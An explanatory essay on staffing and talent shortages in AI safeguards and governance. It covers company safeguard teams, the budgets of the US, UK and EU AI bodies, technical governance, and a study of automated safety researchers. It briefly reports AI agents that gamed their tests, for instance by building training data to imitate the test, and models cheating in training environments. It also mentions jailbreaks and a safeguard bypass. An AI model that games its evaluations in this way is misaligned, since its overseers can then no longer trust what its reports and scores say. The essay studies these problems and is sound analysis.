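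One reader of the proposal concluded that safety culture, meaning how seriously a company takes safety when it is inconvenient, was probably the only bottleneck. Another pointed out that a company's safety culture might weaken because a biology student who keeps getting banned by mistake would move to a competitor with looser rules, and might even pay more. A third reader, who tests models for biological risk, thought the hard part was open-weight models, which the proposal doesn't cover.

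The comment about safety culture seems mostly right for models that companies host, though it understates how hard cybersecurity is. The third reader is right about open-weight models, because even a careful developer can't apply a method that nobody has invented. More researchers could therefore make a real difference for those models.

### How companies find people when they want them

In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by transferring staff from other teams. It doesn't give the original number, so we can't tell how many people it moved. But it found them within weeks among its own staff, so management's priorities had been limiting the work more than the job market had. The transfers also suggest that the team had been too small until shortly before the launch. Amazon's researchers then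 found their bypass within two days, though a larger safeguards team might have missed it too.

A bigger transfer had begun in early April, when Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers who had been training new models switched to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Much of this effort went into protecting Anthropic's own systems, which matters for misuse mainly because someone who stole the model weights could avoid the company's safeguards.

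These moves are good evidence that a rich AI company can find technical staff for safety when it is willing to delay other work. We can't infer much from them about a small developer or a government agency, which has no large pool of engineers to draw on.

The same post also contains some evidence of a shortage. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged problems, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. The company stopped changing these environments for about a month to catch up. This work concerned cheating by models rather than misuse by people, but a company that monitors its users can develop the same kind of backlog. More reviewers would help, and so would slower product releases.

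Hiring does less to fix poor coordination. Anthropic says many of its safety goals will require people in different departments to work together. Its researchers had already built bioweapon classifiers, for example, but according to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

Surveys that ask AI safety organisations whether they need more staff can't settle the question either, because nearly every employer would like more good applicants and can easily say so. Projects that have money and computing power but nobody to run them would be better evidence of a talent shortage. Lists of people in the field can't replace that evidence. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) names 15 people who work on classifiers, monitors and similar safeguards, but as examples rather than a full count.

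### What governments are short of

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more at a company. Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

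UK AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this at almost six times the funding of CAISI, the American centre, and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. Transformer's ratio seems to be lower because it counts a temporary loan to the American centre.

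The extra money appears to help. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though the American testers may have found flaws that the companies didn't publish. Anthropic says both governments' testers "materially improved the security of our systems", but it has an incentive to praise governments it works with.

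But the American centre's biggest problem is probably not a lack of skill. Transformer describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It also reports that their tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5, although the head of the export-control bureau suggested otherwise. Companies and other agencies have no legal duty to follow the centre's advice. If its researchers thought as highly of Fable 5's original safeguards as Anthropic says, doubling their number would not have kept the model online.

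The centre has also lost people and influence because of politics. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear the move will let politics affect the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Higher salaries would do little to attract scientists who expect officials to suppress their results.

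The European Union has the opposite problem. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act and can demand access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* But the usefulness of these powers depends on the staff who exercise them. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units responsible for enforcement.

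DG CONNECT (2026), the Commission department in charge of the office, expects about 40 contract posts to open in 2027 for technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. If it filled them all and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) gives several reasons for the office's trouble recruiting. It advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. Hiring took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs. Staff also had to be EU citizens. At least two left for UK AISI, which can pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. The shortage of talent was real, but the EU's own hiring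 rules contributed to it, and changing them might bring in more experts than training new ones would.

| Body | People | Powers over companies | What it most seems to lack (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff | None of its own | Authority, stable leadership and money |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | No direct regulatory powers | Authority |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, 71 of them in the enforcement units | Can demand information and access to models | Technical staff |

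### Why access rules need engineers

Technical AI governance is the technical work that lets institutions set and enforce rules for AI. It includes measuring how much computing power a company has used and finding ways for a regulator to inspect a model without exposing its weights to theft.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes three things that authorities may need to restrict: training a model, running it, and modifying it after the original training. Each restriction calls for different technical work. To limit training, officials might need to detect when a developer splits one large project between several data centres. To limit who runs a model, they might need to know which model a rented chip is running. To limit modification, they would need a way to distinguish a customer who is adapting a model for medical records from one who is removing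 its refusals. Limits on training can't contain a dangerous model that already exists, so a government whose experts all worked on training would lack the expertise to restrict that model's use or modification.

Officials also need technical staff when they write the rules. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that regulators can't set sensible computing thresholds or audit requirements unless they understand how companies train and deploy models. The nationality rule in the June directive on Fable 5 shows what can happen when regulators lack that understanding.

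Governments can bring in outside experts. The EU AI Office, for example, can appoint scientists to evaluate a model, which should ease its shortage of experts, though it still needs enough knowledgeable staff to choose them and understand their findings. Technical expertise is also unusually valuable at a regulator, but only if the regulator has the power to use it, because one good engineer there can influence several companies at once, whereas an engineer at a company mostly improves that company's models.

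### Would companies do the work anyway?

The value of outside research depends on what would have happened without it. If a university researcher invents a better classifier that an AI company would have built four months later, the researcher has contributed four months of better protection. The contribution is much larger if nobody else would have built it.

Companies already have reasons to protect the models they sell. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says that developers of the most advanced models have committed to researching, testing and sharing safeguards. This commitment doesn't determine how much they will spend, but Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper to run without waiting for outsiders, who would have lacked its traffic data and its models' internal signals. Another outside researcher working on classifiers for hosted models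 therefore probably adds less than the importance of the subject suggests.

Independent testing is different, because a company can't provide an independent opinion of itself. A September 2026 GovAI paper proposes embedded assessments, which it says allow a deeper look at risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. An assessor with this access might have noticed well before eleven months had passed that the contractors' classifiers were off.

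Companies that make their money from closed models also have little reason to develop safeguards for open ones. Researchers at a nonprofit, a government institute and a university ran the main experiment on filtering biological data from open-weight models. Developers who release their weights have more reason to work on such safeguards, but they earn less from each model and can't charge the public for preventing harm.

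Identity checks that protect privacy may instead be neglected because companies benefit from knowing who their customers are. In principle, a biosafety authority could give a scientist a digital credential that proves she is certified without revealing her name. The AI company would see a valid certificate and a code that stays the same each time she returns, so it could still limit her to one account or ban her. The authority would know her name but not her questions, and a court could order the authority and the company to combine their records. Engineers would still have to deal with stolen credentials and keep her questions from revealing who she is. A company has little to gain from solving these problems if most of its customers are willing to upload a passport.

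Some public money is available for neglected work. UK AISI, which calls safeguards research urgently needed, created a fund that gives academics and nonprofits grants of up to £200,000. A grant of that size could pay for a small team for a year but would buy little time on the computers used to train leading models. Outside researchers may therefore run short of computing power and model access before they run short of skilled people.

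### Can AI do some of the research?

If AI systems can develop safeguards themselves, a shortage of researchers matters less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can, using ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and checked the scores. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

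The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people worked on.

The comparison is biased towards the agents. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. Chen and colleagues recognise both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The costs are easier to compare. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person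 would earn in eight hours.

The agents mostly refined published methods. Anthropic reports that 98% of their proposals for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used a single known technique. The agents therefore look more like a substitute for engineers who adapt existing methods than for researchers who invent new ones. They also need supervision, since a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 records of their work, including building training data to imitate the test.

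Automated research is least reliable where the test is a poor guide to real misuse. The agents had to beat a fixed set of jailbreaks, but criminals will change their methods. Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but these checks aren't meant to detect over-blocking, so a model could pass all three and still refuse a virologist's harmless questions. Somebody has to design better tests and decide how many false positives are acceptable, and this may become the main work of human safeguards researchers.

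Anthropic has published the software that runs these agents, so other developers can use it on their own models. A shortage of engineers is therefore much less of an excuse for weak safeguards, though a company would still have to pay for the computing power and accept a model that refuses more requests.
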